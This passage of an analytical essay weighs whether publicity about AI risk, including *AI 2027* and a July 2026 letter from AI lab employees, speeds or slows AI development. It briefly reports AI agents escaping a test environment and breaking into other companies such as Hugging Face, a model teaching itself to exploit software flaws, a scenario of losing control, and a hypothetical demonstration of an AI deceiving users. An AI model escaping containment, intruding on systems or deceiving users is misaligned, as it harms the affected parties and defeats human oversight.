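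Some of the response didn't last, either. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, while the data centres companies had built in the meantime kept running. How long a boost lasted made a large difference to the estimates of harm, and it should matter as much for estimates of benefit.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Many critics said in 2023 that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. If they were right, part of the benefit of those warnings came from drawing attention away from other work on AI's risks.

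Late in 2023, a forum user looked for evidence that warnings about speculative AI dangers were distracting from present-day harms and found little. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring's warnings than before them. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

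The same post compared Google searches, using a model in which general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction risk and other topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no other hidden cause affects two topics at once, an assumption its author admitted was untrue. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so a few months of data would miss a slow change. When interest in AI grows this quickly, a topic can attract more people while its share of attention shrinks.

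Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who had read dramatic warnings about the future remained highly concerned about present problems. This is better evidence because the researchers controlled what people read. But the experiments measured concern through surveys, and a legislator who is concerned about both may have time for only one AI bill.

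### Who can act on the news

A stronger reason to doubt the benefits of publicity is that more people and money are ready to act on news of what AI can do than on news of what could go wrong. James Payor made this argument about publishing interpretability research. Funding in 2023 was lopsided. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, about 2% of the $10 billion that Habryka thought ChatGPT had added to investment in AI.

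Good news about AI is also easier to act on than bad news. An investor who reads about an impressive model can buy shares the same day, and an executive can move engineers to a new project within a week. A regulator may need a new law first, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Many voters also have money at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market that depends on AI at roughly 40%.

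But if companies would slow down only together, each needs to know that the others are worried, and publicity is a good way for them to learn this. So a warning may achieve nothing for years, then have a large effect once enough people have heard it. If one burst of publicity raised the chance of a one-year slowdown by one percentage point, the expected delay would be 0.01 × 365, or about 3.7 days. By comparison, an extra $10 billion of AI spending in 2026 would bring powerful AI forward by less than nine days. The smaller audience could therefore still matter as much as the larger one, but nobody knows whether a typical warning raises the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point or by 0.01 percentage points.

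### AI 2027

Like METR's chart, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* could change the pace of AI almost only by attracting attention. The scenario, published in April 2025, imagines an American company automating its own research while racing China, until its systems far exceed human ability. In one ending the race continues and people lose control, and in the other the company slows down in time.

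Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. That is remarkable reach for a forecast, but it is hard to find anything a reader did differently because of it.

The Trump administration later took more interest in AI safety. Axios traces its change of role to April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. That was a year after the scenario came out, and the disclosure would have alarmed even officials who had never heard of the scenario. The scenario may have helped some officials recognize the significance of Mythos sooner, but this is a guess.

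A story in which the first company to automate research leaves everyone else behind could also persuade readers to hurry, though there is no direct evidence of this either. The AI Futures Project argued at the time that AI companies already had investors "beating at their doors", citing Safe Superintelligence, which had a $30 billion valuation and no product. With that much investor interest, another vivid forecast can't have brought in much more money. It might have mattered more to a government official who had not thought about a race with China before.

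The group didn't expect a large public reaction. It predicted that only 4% of people would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, partly because these answers are hard to shift even when many people are worried. Climate change, for example, had just got 1%.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

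The number of signatures grew from 1,171 in an early version to 1,386 by September. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The count used LinkedIn to estimate how many people worked at each company.

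Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter understated the danger, and objected especially to the phrase "To realize AI's potential". Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought stronger language would have attracted fewer signatures. Warnings often involve this trade-off, and the version that attracts the most attention may convey less about the risk.

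A lot happened in the next few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost at once. In response to it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues spent most of a week drafting possible rules for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). On 12 September, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and supported giving outside evaluators access to AI companies.

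The letter may not deserve credit for all of this, since most of the people involved gave other reasons. A week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter in *STATEMENT* (2026), he mentioned break-ins by AI models first. The sponsors of three state AI laws cited similar incidents in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for the title of his September essay, but said that the Hugging Face incident and the recent acceleration in AI progress had convinced him. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), noted that the September consensus followed an Anthropic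 researcher's resignation and public warning.

The companies were also concerned before the letter. Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause AI, and OpenAI helped word the letter. With so many other prompts, the letter's substitution share is probably high, and a substitute would probably have appeared within weeks. Anyone who excuses a chatbot launch because rivals had one ready should discount the letter's achievements just as heavily.

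The statement probably still had some effect of its own. People who reject a pause can accept the word "pacing." John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more hopeful about how companies and governments would handle the risk, though partly because of other evidence from the previous two months. Mowshowitz also pointed out that a letter can change a forecast just by revealing support that already existed.

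Publicity of this kind could also speed up AI. Chief scientists were saying publicly that their companies might soon automate AI research, which many investors would take as a reason to buy shares. When Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on 30 November, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The shares had dipped below their initial offering price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a rebound. As with EntreMed, the higher price didn't fund any research by itself.

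Governments may react to such warnings by trying to develop advanced AI first. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, took the letter seriously and proposed seven goals to address its concerns, including extending America's lead over other countries. A reader objected that this could speed up the work that the signers wanted to be able to slow down. Fist and Khan respond to this worry in general by saying that a longer lead gives the United States more time to manage the risks. Nobody has estimated how much the letter will speed up or slow down AI, and the evidence is too thin to say which effect is larger.

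### Why the two estimates belong apart

Suppose a safety group wants to publish a striking demonstration of an AI system deceiving its users. The group estimates that the publicity would bring powerful AI forward by 1.5 weeks, and that the safety work it prompted would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. One member thinks each week of acceleration raises that chance by 0.01 points. She favours publishing, because it would add 0.015 points of risk and remove 0.03. Another member thinks each week adds 0.05 points. He opposes publishing, because the acceleration would add 0.075 points, more than the safety work would remove.

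The benefit can change the decision, but AI still arrives 1.5 weeks sooner. These two people can agree on the estimate of acceleration but disagree about whether the benefit is worth it. If the group reported only that publishing was good on balance, the second member couldn't check that answer against his own view of the risk. A small net effect could also mean either that hardly anyone noticed the demonstration or that it brought in both billions of dollars and a strict new law.

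Some safety benefits also change when AI arrives. A law that slows training causes a delay that can be measured in days or weeks, like the acceleration from investment. The group should report both effects, for example 1.5 weeks sooner through investment and 0.5 weeks later through a better chance of regulation. Readers can subtract one from the other to get the net acceleration, but they may want to discount the delay more because it depends on what governments decide.

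Keeping the figures separate also guards against wishful thinking, because safety researchers meet the students and officials their work has inspired but rarely meet investors who read about it and bought more chips.
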